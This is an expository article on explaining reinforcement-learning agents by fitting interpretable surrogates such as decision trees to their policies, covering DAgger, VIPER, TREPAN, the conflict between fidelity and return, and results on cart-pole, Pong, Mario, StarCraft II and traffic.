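# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents by fitting interpretable models to their policies

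## What a surrogate of an agent is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers have used it to train agents that play video games, move robots and dispatch elevators. An agent usually chooses its actions with a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a large number of numerical weights. Nobody can read the reasons for an action from those weights.

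A surrogate is a readable model that researchers fit to an agent's behaviour and then study in the agent's place. It can be, for example, a decision tree, a list of rules, a short program or a graph of states. The agent's neural network normally still performs the task, and the surrogate explains it. Training a simpler model to reproduce the outputs of a more complex one is called distillation. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it matches the agent on a stated set of states. The match is rarely perfect, and Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the explanation is only an approximation of the original policy.

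### The agent's task

Cart-pole is a small test problem that appears often in this literature. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and a controller has to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. In the common software version, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the controller receives four numbers at every step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each step earns a reward of 1. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

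Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here, the possible combinations of the four numbers), a set of actions (left and right), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. The state therefore has to include the velocities, because position and angle alone don't show whether the pole is falling or swinging back up.

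A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The return is the total reward over an episode. Many methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return from step t is Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …. Without discounting, the return in cart-pole is the number of steps before the episode ends. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows the policy. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

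The gap between Q-values shows how much a choice matters. When the pole is upright and still, pushing either way works, and the two Q-values are nearly equal. When the pole is leaning far to the right and falling, a push to the left may make the fall impossible to stop. A state in which a wrong action loses much of the future reward is called a critical state.

Policies also differ in which states they visit. A policy's state distribution is how often each state occurs when that policy chooses the actions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) define it as the distribution of states at each step, given that the policy chose all the earlier actions, averaged over the T steps of the task. A good cart-pole policy keeps the pole close to upright nearly all the time, while a bad one soon lets it reach steep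 angles, which ends the episode.

### Copying the agent's choices

The most common surrogate is a decision tree. A tree for cart-pole might first test whether the pole leans right. If it does, the tree then tests whether the pole is already swinging back to the left faster than a certain speed. If so, the tree outputs "push left", and otherwise "push right". A mirror-image test handles a pole that leans left. This tree has three tests, called internal nodes, and four end points, called leaves, each of which holds an action. Because each test compares a single number with a threshold, every leaf covers a box-shaped region of states. Approximating a slanted boundary, such as one that depends on the sum of angle and velocity, therefore takes a staircase of small boxes, which requires a larger tree.

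Fitting a tree to an agent is a case of imitation learning, in which a learner reproduces an expert's behaviour from examples. Here the agent is the expert and the surrogate is the learner. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, researchers record the states the agent visits and the action it takes in each, then use ordinary supervised learning to train the surrogate to predict the action from the state.

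Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples come independently from one fixed distribution. A policy breaks that assumption because its actions affect which states come next. A competent cart-pole agent rarely lets the pole lean far, so the records of its behavior contain few steep angles. If the surrogate takes control and pushes the wrong way once, the pole leans further than it did in almost any recorded state. The surrogate was fitted to few examples like this, so it is more likely to err again.

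Ross and colleagues quantified this. Suppose a copy errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. In each of T steps it has a chance ε of making its first mistake, and in the worst case that mistake leads to mistakes on all the remaining steps, so the expected number of mistakes can grow as T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 500 steps, T²ε is 250. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the same rate would give an average of half a mistake per episode. The quadratic growth is a worst case, but it does occur in some problems.

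Ross and colleagues also give a bound that can be lower, using the copy's error rate ε on the states it reaches itself. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small when the expert can easily recover from a mistake, but it can be as large as T when a single mistake is fatal, in which case the bound rises to T²ε and is no longer an improvement.

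Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), aims for a low error rate on the copy's own states. Applied to an agent and a surrogate, it runs as follows:

1. The agent performs the task, and the algorithm records each state with the agent's action.
2. The algorithm fits a surrogate to the records.
3. The surrogate performs the task. For every state that it reaches, the algorithm asks the agent which action it would take there, and records the answer.
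4. The algorithm adds the new records to the old ones, fits a new surrogate to the whole collection and goes back to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the surrogate that does best in validation.

In one variant, the agent makes some of the choices in step 3 during early rounds, because a poor early surrogate reaches states that a better one never would. In practice, letting the surrogate make every choice after the first round often worked best. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. DAgger did better than earlier methods on both. A trained network is in one respect a more convenient expert than a person, because software can easily query it about many states.

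DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the best model of the chosen kind can match the expert on the collected states. If the surrogate must be a tree with four leaves, even the best such tree may often disagree with the agent, and further rounds of data will not help. Errors compound only when the surrogate controls the actions or when somebody uses it to forecast many steps ahead, so they do not compound in a tree that only labels states the agent has already reached.

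### Surrogates among other explanations

Some researchers train a policy that is readable by construction instead of an opaque one. Milani and colleagues describe CUSTARD, a 2021 method that adds actions for building a decision tree to the agent's task. It uses neural networks during training, but the final policy is the tree. Fidelity is not an issue because the tree has no other policy to match. A surrogate, by contrast, is fitted after training and leaves the agent unchanged.

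Saliency maps, another common tool, are images that highlight the parts of the input that mattered for a decision. One way to make them is to blur a patch of the screen and measure how much the policy's output changes. The map shows where the relevant information was, but it does not contain a rule. Milani and colleagues consider saliency insufficient for explaining agents because the conclusions people draw from it are highly subjective.

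Researchers can also show clips of the agent at work. A method called HIGHLIGHTS picks states with a large gap between the best and worst Q-values and shows the agent's behaviour around each. These clips contain no approximation because they record what the agent did. However, viewers still have to guess the rule behind the behaviour, and Milani and colleagues note that a selection of extreme moments does little to show how the agent's behaviours fit together. A surrogate provides an explicit rule that also covers states not shown in any clip, but its predictions may be wrong.

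Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole policy, and a local explanation accounts for one decision or a small region of states. A decision tree can serve as both, since the whole tree describes the policy and the path from the root to one leaf accounts for one action. Perhaps for this reason, surveys of the field classify decision trees differently. Milani and colleagues sorted 49 papers by the part of the agent that each explains. They put fitted trees and formulas under "feature importance", next to saliency maps, because these account for single actions. They put graphs of grouped states and finite-state machines under "policy-level", and a causal model of how actions affect the environment under a third heading, for explanations that draw on the training process or the task.

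*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and classifies them first by what they explain, which may be a policy, a sequence of events or a single action. It treats fitted trees as explanations of the policy because their main product is a readable policy, which can then be used to explain any single action. This seems the better placement for surrogates because it keeps trees, graphs and programs together. The survey counts 17 works that fit trees, nine that fit graphs, five that fit programs, and two each that fit rules and equations. A larger group of 54 works uses policies that are readable by construction. The boundaries between categories are loose. For example, the survey has a separate heading for methods that group similar states, although one of them, ASAP, also produces a graph of the agent's behaviour.

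### What a method may know about the agent

Saulières separates model-agnostic methods, which treat the agent as a black box, from model-specific ones, which work only for a certain type of policy. "Black box" covers quite different situations, so a finer division is useful.

| Access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Logged behaviour only | Behaviour cloning, and counts of which states and actions follow which |
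| Queries to the agent | The agent's choice in states that the logs do not contain |
| A simulator of the task | New episodes, including ones with the surrogate in control |
| The agent's Q-function | A measure of how much each choice matters |
| The agent's weights or memory | A model of what goes on inside the network |

These levels of access are not strictly ordered. DAgger needs queries and a simulator, but no Q-function. VIPER, a tree-fitting method, also uses Q-values to focus on critical states. Methods that convert a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) into a finite-state machine need to read that memory. A developer can usually provide all of this, but an outside auditor may have only logs, which are not enough to determine what the agent would do in a situation it never encountered.

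Anyone who compares surrogate methods therefore needs to know what each one requires from the agent, what it returns, and how the result was evaluated.

### Origins in rule extraction

The approach is older than deep learning. In the 1990s a number of researchers worked on rule extraction, which Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defines as the task of producing a comprehensible description of a trained network that closely approximates its predictions. Most of these networks were classifiers, which assign a label to each example. An influential survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle in 1995 proposed four criteria for judging the extracted rules, and Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, restates them:

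- Fidelity: how far the rules' outputs agree with the network's.
- Accuracy: how well the rules do on the underlying task, measured on examples they have not met before.
- Consistency: how stable the rules are when the training conditions vary within reason, for example with a different subset of the data.
- Comprehensibility: how easily a person can read the rules, which researchers often approximate by counting them.

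The criteria need adjusting for agents. A Markov decision process has no list of correct actions to score against, so Bewley replaces accuracy with the surrogate's expected return when it acts, and argues that this goal conflicts with fidelity. The 1995 survey also classified methods by their "translucency", an early version of the question about access. According to the web page *Understanding the data*, translucency concerns whether a method analyses the network's individual nodes.

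Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, an algorithm from the same period that grows a decision tree using only queries to the network, presenting examples and recording the answers. In ordinary tree learning, the tests near the bottom of the tree are based on very few examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples that would reach the node being tested. It first expands the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of examples that arrive at the node and fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network on them. This prioritizes the nodes that account for the most disagreements. On a heart-disease data set, the network classified 84.5% of the test cases correctly. The extracted tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of cases and classified 81.8% correctly, compared with 71.0%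 for a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data.

Craven later applied TREPAN to a reinforcement-learning agent, a network that decided whether each of four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building should stop or continue. He trained the tree on 16,623 state-action pairs from 30 simulated hours of the network running the elevators, all with downward traffic. The resulting tree had only four internal nodes. It chose the same action as the network in 89.4% of states under downward traffic, and in slightly more under two traffic patterns that were missing from its training data. Craven found that most disagreements occurred where the network's Q-values for stopping and continuing were almost equal, so the choice mattered little. He suggested giving the tree a third output, "either", for such states. All the test states came from runs with the network in control, so the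 fidelity figures do not measure how long passengers would wait if the tree ran the elevators.

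## Copying the agent or solving its task

Craven's elevator tree should also be tested on passengers' waiting times if a building manager wants to replace the network with it. A manager who keeps the network and reads the tree to understand it needs to know whether the tree describes the network and its faults correctly. Researchers often pursue both aims at once, and the two can conflict.

### The dilemma in rule extraction

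Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, identified a conflict between two of the four criteria from the 1995 survey, fidelity and accuracy. Let N(x) be the label that a network gives to an example x, R(x) the label that the extracted rules give, and h(x) the correct label. Over a set of test examples:

- fidelity = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ N(x)]
- accuracy = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

When the network gets an example x wrong, the rules cannot match both the network's output N(x) and the correct label h(x). Reproducing the network's mistake lowers their accuracy, while giving the correct label lowers their fidelity.

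Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the network makes mistakes. Where the network is right, as on most of Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease cases, rules that match it are right too. Improving a poor surrogate therefore usually raises both scores, and the choice between them becomes pressing only when the surrogate is already close to the network. Zhou cites several studies in which the extracted rules were more accurate than the network. Making such rules match the network perfectly would lower their accuracy to the network's level.

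Zhou concluded that the field had confused two goals. In "rule extraction using neural networks", researchers use the network only as a tool for building an accurate and readable system, so they should leave fidelity out of the evaluation. In "rule extraction for neural networks", they want to understand how a particular network works, and should leave out accuracy instead. Rules that are more accurate than the network are worse for this second purpose, because they misdescribe the network wherever they correct its errors.

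High fidelity does not guarantee accuracy either. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports that in some regression tasks, where a model predicts a number, linear surrogates closely approximated a neural network but predicted less accurately than it did. Some surrogates were also less accurate than a linear model fitted directly to the data. The surrogates missed the structure that made the network more accurate.

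### The same dilemma for agents

Bewley argues that the conflict is sharper for agents. Expected value takes the place of accuracy, and a surrogate with a high value is not necessarily faithful. If the agent is poor, a surrogate that performs well must differ from it. Even a surrogate with the same value as the agent may not be faithful, because very different policies can earn the same return. Two surrogates with equal fidelity can also perform very differently, since one may make its mistakes in harmless states and the other in disastrous ones, and each mistake changes which states come next. Because optimising one measure does not secure the other, researchers have to decide what the surrogate is for. They should judge a replacement by its return and an explanation by its fidelity. Like Zhou, Bewley sees "no coherent halfway point" between the two aims.

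Suppose a cart-pole agent balances the pole well but lets the cart drift slowly to the right, so that its episodes end after about 400 steps, when the cart has moved too far from the centre. A small tree that also steers the cart back would last all 500 steps. The tree would be a better controller than the agent, but it would be wrong as an explanation because it doesn't reproduce the drift, which is the fault a developer would most want to find.

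### What there is to measure

A typical formula for fidelity, which *ReShap* (2026) uses, is the fraction of states in a set S where the surrogate and the agent output the same action. The formula doesn't specify which states belong in S. Bewley distinguishes three choices of S, and adds measures based on value and on the states and actions that occur. In the table below, π is the agent's policy, σ is the surrogate's, and d(π) and d(σ) are their state distributions.

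| Measure | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on the agent's states | Pr[σ(s) = π(s)], with s drawn from d(π) | Mistakes in rare states, even disastrous ones, and in states that only the surrogate reaches |
| Fidelity on the surrogate's states | Pr[σ(s) = π(s)], with s drawn from d(σ) | Behaviour in states that the agent visits and the surrogate does not |
| Fidelity on selected states | Pr[σ(s) = π(s)], with s drawn from a chosen set | Everything outside the set |
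| Surrogate's expected value | V̄(σ): the average value of s under σ, with s drawn from d(σ) | Whether the surrogate behaves like the agent at all |
| Gap in value | The absolute difference between V̄(σ) and V̄(π) | Different behaviour that earns the same return |
| Difference in occupancy | Δ(ρ(σ), ρ(π)), where ρ is how often each state-action pair occurs | Which decisions caused the difference, and behaviour in states that neither policy visits |

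Most experiments replace V̄ with the average return per episode. For occupancy, Δ is often the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two probability distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Bewley points out that only one policy produces any given occupancy, so a surrogate that matched the agent's occupancy perfectly would also match the agent on every other measure. This holds only for states the agent visits, because occupancy contains no information about how the agent would act in other states. A small tree usually can't match the agent's occupancy perfectly, and reducing Δ without reaching zero may not improve either fidelity or value.

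Counting matches does not work when actions are continuous, such as the amount of force to apply, because two policies will almost never output exactly the same number. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, therefore measure fidelity by the mean squared error between the two actions, and separately report the ratio of the surrogate's return to the agent's. An average error can still hide a difference in how the two policies act. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree fitted to an agent that balances a pendulum. The tree's forces rose and fell with the agent's, but the tree switched rapidly between a few fixed force levels, while the agent made fine continuous adjustments. Someone who read the tree as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the agent works by thresholds.

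Another difficulty is that when an agent chooses its actions at random from a distribution, even a perfect description of the distribution cannot predict every draw. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which fits a surrogate to an agent built on a large language model, divides the surrogate's accuracy by the rate at which the agent repeats its own decisions. The paper measures this rate by replaying the agent about 20 times on each of 1,998 recorded situations and counting how often a fresh draw matches the recorded decision. The ratio can exceed 1. Suppose an agent has two actions and takes its favourite with probability 0.8, with each action the favourite in half of the states. A fresh draw matches the recorded action 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), whereas a surrogate that always outputs the favourite matches it 80% of the time. This surrogate scores about 1.18 even though it leaves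 out the agent's randomness.

### A chain on which the measures disagree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which introduced VIPER, constructs a small task in which the surrogate that matches the agent more often earns less reward. The task can have any length. One version has nine positions in a row, numbered −4 to 4, and allows 15 steps. A policy starts at 0 and can move left or right. From −3 it can also move down to a goal worth 15. Position 4, at the right-hand end, is worth 15 − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. No other position is worth anything. The episode ends after either reward, or when the policy moves left from −4.

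The agent moves left three times and then down, and earns 15. It would also move left if placed anywhere from 1 to 3, since it would still have time to reach the goal. Suppose only two surrogates are available, one that always moves left and one that always moves right.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the surrogate's own path | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Matches on the agent's path | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
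| Return | 0 | 15 − α |
| Gap to the agent's return | 15 | α |

The left-moving surrogate differs from the agent only at −3, where it passes the goal and continues to the dead end, losing the whole reward. The right-moving surrogate makes four mistakes. The first three lose no reward, because the agent could still turn round and reach the goal, but the fourth, the step from 3 to 4, reduces the reward by α. This surrogate matches the agent only at position 4, where moving right is the only option. The left-moving surrogate's fourth match, at −4, is also at a position with only one option, and the agent never visits it.

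Bastani and colleagues conclude that counting mismatches favours the worse policy. This is true if the fitted model is meant to replace the agent, but the choice is less clear if it is meant to explain the agent. "It always goes right" earns nearly as much as the agent but is wrong about every move the agent makes. "It always goes left" is correct about three moves out of four but leaves out the goal, which is the reason for those three moves. An accurate description, "It goes left until −3, then down", needs one more test. To find out what a description is missing, somebody has to look at where the mismatches occur, not just at fidelity or return.

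### Evidence from Mario and simulated traffic

Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees*, fitted a soft decision tree to the policy of an agent that plays a Mario game. An ordinary tree sends each state down one branch. In a soft tree, each node converts a weighted sum of all the inputs into a probability of going right, and each leaf holds a probability for every action. The tree is trained to bring these action probabilities close to the agent's own. The input was a 10 × 10 grid around Mario, with a number in each cell for the kind of object there. Coppens and colleagues could therefore draw each node's weights as a heat map over the grid, and they used these maps to interpret the policy. Bewley (2020), in *Weekly Readings #14*, found their discussion of the maps only "semi-convincing", and objected that numbering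 the kinds of object puts them in an artificial order.

Coppens and colleagues trained the trees to match the agent but evaluated them by the reward the trees collected in the game. According to Bewley, this reward levelled off at about 30% below the agent's, with no gain when the depth rose from six to seven, which doubles the size of the tree. Bewley takes this as a clear case of fidelity and value diverging. The plateau fits that reading, but it would also appear if the larger tree matched the agent no better than the smaller one. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing fidelity as well as reward at the two depths.

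*Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) reports both measures for simulated traffic. The researchers recorded 11 vehicles on five tracks. Every vehicle followed the same policy, which chose among five levels of acceleration. They studied two policies, both controllers they had written by hand rather than trained agents. One was a decision tree with 39 leaves, so a surrogate tree could in principle copy it exactly. The other included a feedback controller that no finite tree can reproduce. The researchers grew large trees on 125,000 examples, pruned them to several sizes, and measured how often each tree chose the controller's action on new data. This accuracy never rose above about 97.5% for the second controller. They then used the trees to drive, and counted collisions and traffic jams.

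The largest trees reached more than 99.9% accuracy, which must be for the controller that was itself a tree. Yet according to Bewley's later account, medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees with fewer leaves may change acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly. If so, the pruned trees drove better because they left out some of the changes in acceleration that the larger trees had copied.

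This evidence is weaker than the ratio makes it seem. Apart from the most heavily pruned ones, the trees averaged only one or two failures per 100 episodes on the copyable controller and three or four on the other, so a handful of failures can produce a factor of two. Bewley and colleagues also report that the failure results broadly followed accuracy across the whole experiment, and that trees with unsuitable input features did badly on both measures. The study supports the claim that the last fraction of a percent of fidelity need not improve driving, but it does not show that fidelity and performance are generally unrelated.

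*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports larger mismatches between how often a surrogate agrees with its agent and how well it plays. One surrogate matched its agent in 82.9% of states but played badly, while another, in a different game, matched in only 54.7% and played well.

A surrogate can have a fault that its agent lacks. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a simplified game of Pong played perfectly in 50 test games, but a verification program found a starting position from which it could lose. The original network did not lose from that position. Bastani and colleagues prove properties of the tree, which they intend to use as the controller. Bewley criticises the paper for using such trees to prove properties of the agent. The paper does not do this, but the criticism applies to any reader who takes a proof about the tree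 as a proof about the network.

### Fidelity as part of the objective

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the opposite complaint to that of Bastani and colleagues. They argue that methods such as VIPER favour high reward over consistency with the agent, and so fail as explanations. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for differing from the agent:

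U − η(π(a|s) − σ(a|s))²

Here U is the return, π(a|s) and σ(a|s) are the probabilities that the agent and the surrogate give to an action, and η sets the weight of fidelity. Because this objective is hard to optimise directly, their algorithm approximates it in rounds. It collects new episodes with a mixture of the agent and the current surrogate, fits a new surrogate, and keeps whichever surrogate scores better with the penalty included. It also keeps a ranking of up to ten surrogates, which it compares in short tests after each round.

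Liu and colleagues tested the method on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the results below, consistency is the share of actions that match the agent's.

| Surrogate | Win rate, 3 against 3 | Consistency, 3 against 3 | Win rate, 8 against 8 | Consistency, 8 against 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree from DAgger | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| Tree from VIPER | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
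| Tree from the new method | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, new method | 94.4% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Support vector machine, new method | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

In the smaller battle, the new method improved both consistency and win rate. One would expect this when the surrogates are still far from matching a capable agent, since copying it better also means playing better. In the larger battle, consistency hardly varied, but win rates ranged from under 1% to almost 79%. The tree from VIPER and the support vector machine, a classifier that is harder to read than a small tree, differed by less than half a percentage point in consistency, so that measure alone barely distinguishes them.

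Liu and colleagues also combine the two measures into one score, the average of consistency and normalised reward. This score is open to Bewley's objection because a surrogate with perfect reward and 50% consistency scores the same as one with perfect consistency and 50% of the reward. The first would be a good replacement for the agent but a poor explanation of it, and the second would be the opposite.

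### The case for a compromise

A surrogate simple enough to read often cannot match the agent everywhere, so the fitting method must determine which mismatches to accept. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, give the example of an agent that trades a financial asset. Most of the time prices barely move, so buying or not buying makes little difference. A simple surrogate should use its limited capacity to copy the agent's choices at the few moments when prices jump.

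Dispoto and colleagues derive their objective from a lower bound on how the surrogate's expected return J(σ) compares with the agent's:

J(σ) − J(π) ≥ A − γ / (2(1 − γ)³) × D²

The bound uses the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in state s. A is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions over the states that the agent visits, and D is the largest difference between the two policies in any state. The algorithm is designed to raise A while reducing the difference between the policies.

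The bound gives a reason to combine the two terms, but it is a very weak guarantee. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, D² is multiplied by 495,000, while the return cannot exceed 100 if each reward is at most 1. When both policies are deterministic, a different action in a single state makes D at least 1, and the bound then allows any possible loss. In practice, Dispoto and colleagues replace D² with a sum of squared differences over all states and actions.

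The effect of the advantage term also depends on how good the agent is. If the agent is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so the term can only penalise departures from the agent's behaviour that lower the expected return. If the agent has a fault, the action that corrects it has a positive advantage, and the term rewards the surrogate for taking it. This is Zhou's dilemma again, and the objective favours performance in the very cases where an explanation should reveal the fault.

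Weighting the mismatches avoids this problem. VIPER, for example, uses Q-values to give critical states more weight, but it always trains the tree to output the agent's action and does not reward it for choosing a better one. The method still measures fidelity on selected states, but it selects them by degree instead of including some and excluding the rest, which is compatible with Bewley's position. However, if the agent's Q-function is wrong about which states are critical, the states where the tree's errors matter most may receive little weight.

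Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2020) give a different argument for judging a surrogate by its return in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*. In their follow-up work on Mario, they require the surrogate to perform about as well as the agent, so that they do not explain a "degenerate" policy. Bewley, by contrast, holds that a surrogate meant as an explanation should never be run as a policy, just as nobody would field analysis software in a football match.

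Bewley's rule seems too strict, because a test run can reveal an error that an average over states hides. If the surrogate gets much less reward than the agent, the two must act differently somewhere that affects reward, as they do at position −3 in the chain. But a surrogate that gets as much reward as the agent may still behave quite differently. Even a large gap in reward does not show that the surrogate is wrong in the states the agent usually visits, since small errors may have led it into other states.

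The claim that no coherent compromise exists is therefore right about objectives that reward return for its own sake, but not about every objective that uses return. With a low η, the objective of Liu and colleagues would favour the cart-pole tree that steers back to the centre over one that drifts as the agent does. An objective that combined fidelity with a penalty on the gap in value between the tree and the agent would favour the tree that drifts.

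## Decision trees fitted to an agent

Much of the later work on fitted trees extends VIPER or uses it as a baseline. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER in 2018 to produce controllers simple enough for a program to check, so they judged its trees by reward and size. VIPER collects data in rounds, as DAgger does, and gives more weight to critical states.

### How VIPER works

Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

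1. It collects states, with the agent's action in each, as DAgger does. The agent performs the task in the first round, and the latest tree performs it in later ones.
2. It draws a training set from all the records so far, picking each with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
3. It fits a new tree to the drawn records with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.

Like DAgger, VIPER finally keeps the tree that did best in validation.

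CART builds a tree from the root down. At each node it tries every feature and threshold, keeps the test that best separates the recorded actions, and then repeats this on each side of the split. It never goes back to change an earlier test. CART does not use reward, so VIPER changes the training data instead. Records where the choice of action affects reward more tend to appear more often, which gives them more influence on the tests CART picks.

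The weight in step 2 is the difference between the return the agent expects from a state and the return it would get by taking the worst action once and then resuming its policy. Suppose the two Q-values in cart-pole are 99 and 98 when the pole is upright, and 90 and 10 when it is falling. The weights are then 1 and 80, so VIPER is 80 times as likely to draw a record of the falling pole as one of the upright pole.

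With two actions, the weight is exactly the return lost by choosing the wrong one. With more actions, the weight can be too high. For example, if four of five actions are equally good and the fifth is fatal, the state gets a large weight, even though most of the actions the agent didn't choose would do no harm.

Some agents have no Q-function because their training adjusts action probabilities directly, as policy-gradient methods do. For these agents, Bastani and colleagues replace each action's Q-value with the logarithm of its probability. The weight then measures how much more likely the agent is to choose its most probable action than its least probable one. This corresponds to a difference in return only under particular assumptions about how the agent was trained, and an agent can strongly favour one action in a state where the choice has little effect on return.

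### The performance bound

The theory behind VIPER starts from the cost of a single decision. If the surrogate σ takes action σ(s) in state s and the agent then takes over, the loss is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − Q(s, σ(s))

Bastani and colleagues prove that the agent's return minus the surrogate's equals the number of steps T times the average of ℓ over the states the surrogate visits. In the nine-position chain described earlier, for instance, the left-moving surrogate's single mistake accounts for its whole shortfall of 15.

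This loss is hard to minimise directly. Bastani and colleagues therefore replace it with a simpler quantity that is never smaller: roughly, zero where the surrogate matches the agent, and the full weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a) where it does not. They call DAgger with this weighted loss Q-DAgger. The two guarantees on the shortfall in return, each with a further small term left out, are:

- DAgger: at most uTε, where ε is the share of mistakes and u is the most that any one mistake can cost.
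- Q-DAgger: at most Tε′, where ε′ is the average of the weighted loss.

DAgger's bound weights every mistake by the largest loss in return that a mistake in any state could cause, while Q-DAgger's weights each mistake by the largest loss possible in the state where it occurs. Suppose an episode has 500 steps and a copy errs in 1% of states, where a mistake lowers the return by at most 0.1. In some other states a mistake would lower it by 400, but the copy makes none there. DAgger's bound on the lost return is 400 × 500 × 0.01 = 2,000, which is useless if the whole return is 500. Q-DAgger's is 0.1 × 500 × 0.01 = 0.5.

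The proof does not strictly apply to trees. It assumes a learner whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy of its kind. Such learners exist when the loss is convex, meaning that any path leading steadily downhill ends at the lowest point. A tree's loss is not convex, because moving a threshold changes nothing until it passes a data point, and then the loss jumps. VIPER refits a tree to all the data in each round, which imitates a strategy that works in the convex case.

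CART may also miss the best tree of a given size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) includes a task built on "exclusive or", in which one action is right when exactly one of two conditions holds, and the other action is right otherwise. Testing either condition alone gives almost no information about the right action, so CART has little basis for choosing the correct first test. A tree of depth 3 (at most three tests from the root to any leaf) can solve the task perfectly, but VIPER's tree of that depth scored 0.34, where 0 is a random policy and 1 an optimal one.

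### Results from 2018

For the Atari game Pong, the agent was a network that played from screen images and won every game 21 to 0. The tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, extracted from the screen. Over 80 rounds of ten episodes each, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes, including leaves, that also won 21 to 0. Without the weighting, DAgger needed about ten times as many nodes.

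| Points ahead of the opponent | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's tree grows sixfold between a winning margin of 20 points and one of 21, so a reader who can accept a slightly worse player can use a much smaller tree.

In a version of cart-pole where the cart has to keep moving right, a tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) earned the full reward of 200. Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, is at the other extreme. Its tree needed 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

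These results show how large a tree has to be to match a network's performance. They do not include how often the trees chose the same action as the network, so they cannot show how well the trees describe it. The three-node tree is an extreme case. Almost any sensible rule keeps the pole up for 200 steps, so the tree's success is weak evidence of which rule the network follows.

### Fitting the agent's values

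VIPER uses Q-values only to weight its records. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) fits a tree to the Q-values themselves. Such a tree gives the agent's estimated return for each action as well as the action it selects.

A linear model U-tree has ordinary tests at its nodes, but each leaf holds a linear equation that predicts the Q-value as a weighted sum of the features. Each action has its own tree. The algorithm processes data in small batches, sending each record down to its leaf and adjusting that leaf's weights. If the equation stops improving while its error is still large, the algorithm splits the leaf, choosing the test that gives the least variation in Q-values on either side. The tree can be smaller than one whose leaves hold constants, because a single equation can follow a slope that would take many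 constants to approximate.

Liu, Schulte and colleagues compared the U-tree with several standard tree learners on Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A tree learner called M5, which, like the U-tree, puts equations in its leaves, matched the agent's Q-values more closely, with an average error of 0.18 against the U-tree's 0.48. But when the trees drove the car, the U-tree scored higher, with −150 against M5's −179. The agent scored −126. In cart-pole, the U-tree had both a smaller error and a higher score than M5. It scored 148, compared with the agent's 176.

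Liu, Schulte and colleagues attribute this to the data each model learned from. M5 learned from states recorded throughout the agent's training, including its poor early play, and weighted them equally. The best-scoring U-trees learned from states the finished agent encountered during play. A close fit to Q-values may also fail to produce good play because a policy depends only on which Q-value is highest. A small error can change the chosen action when two values are close, while a large error that affects all actions equally changes nothing.

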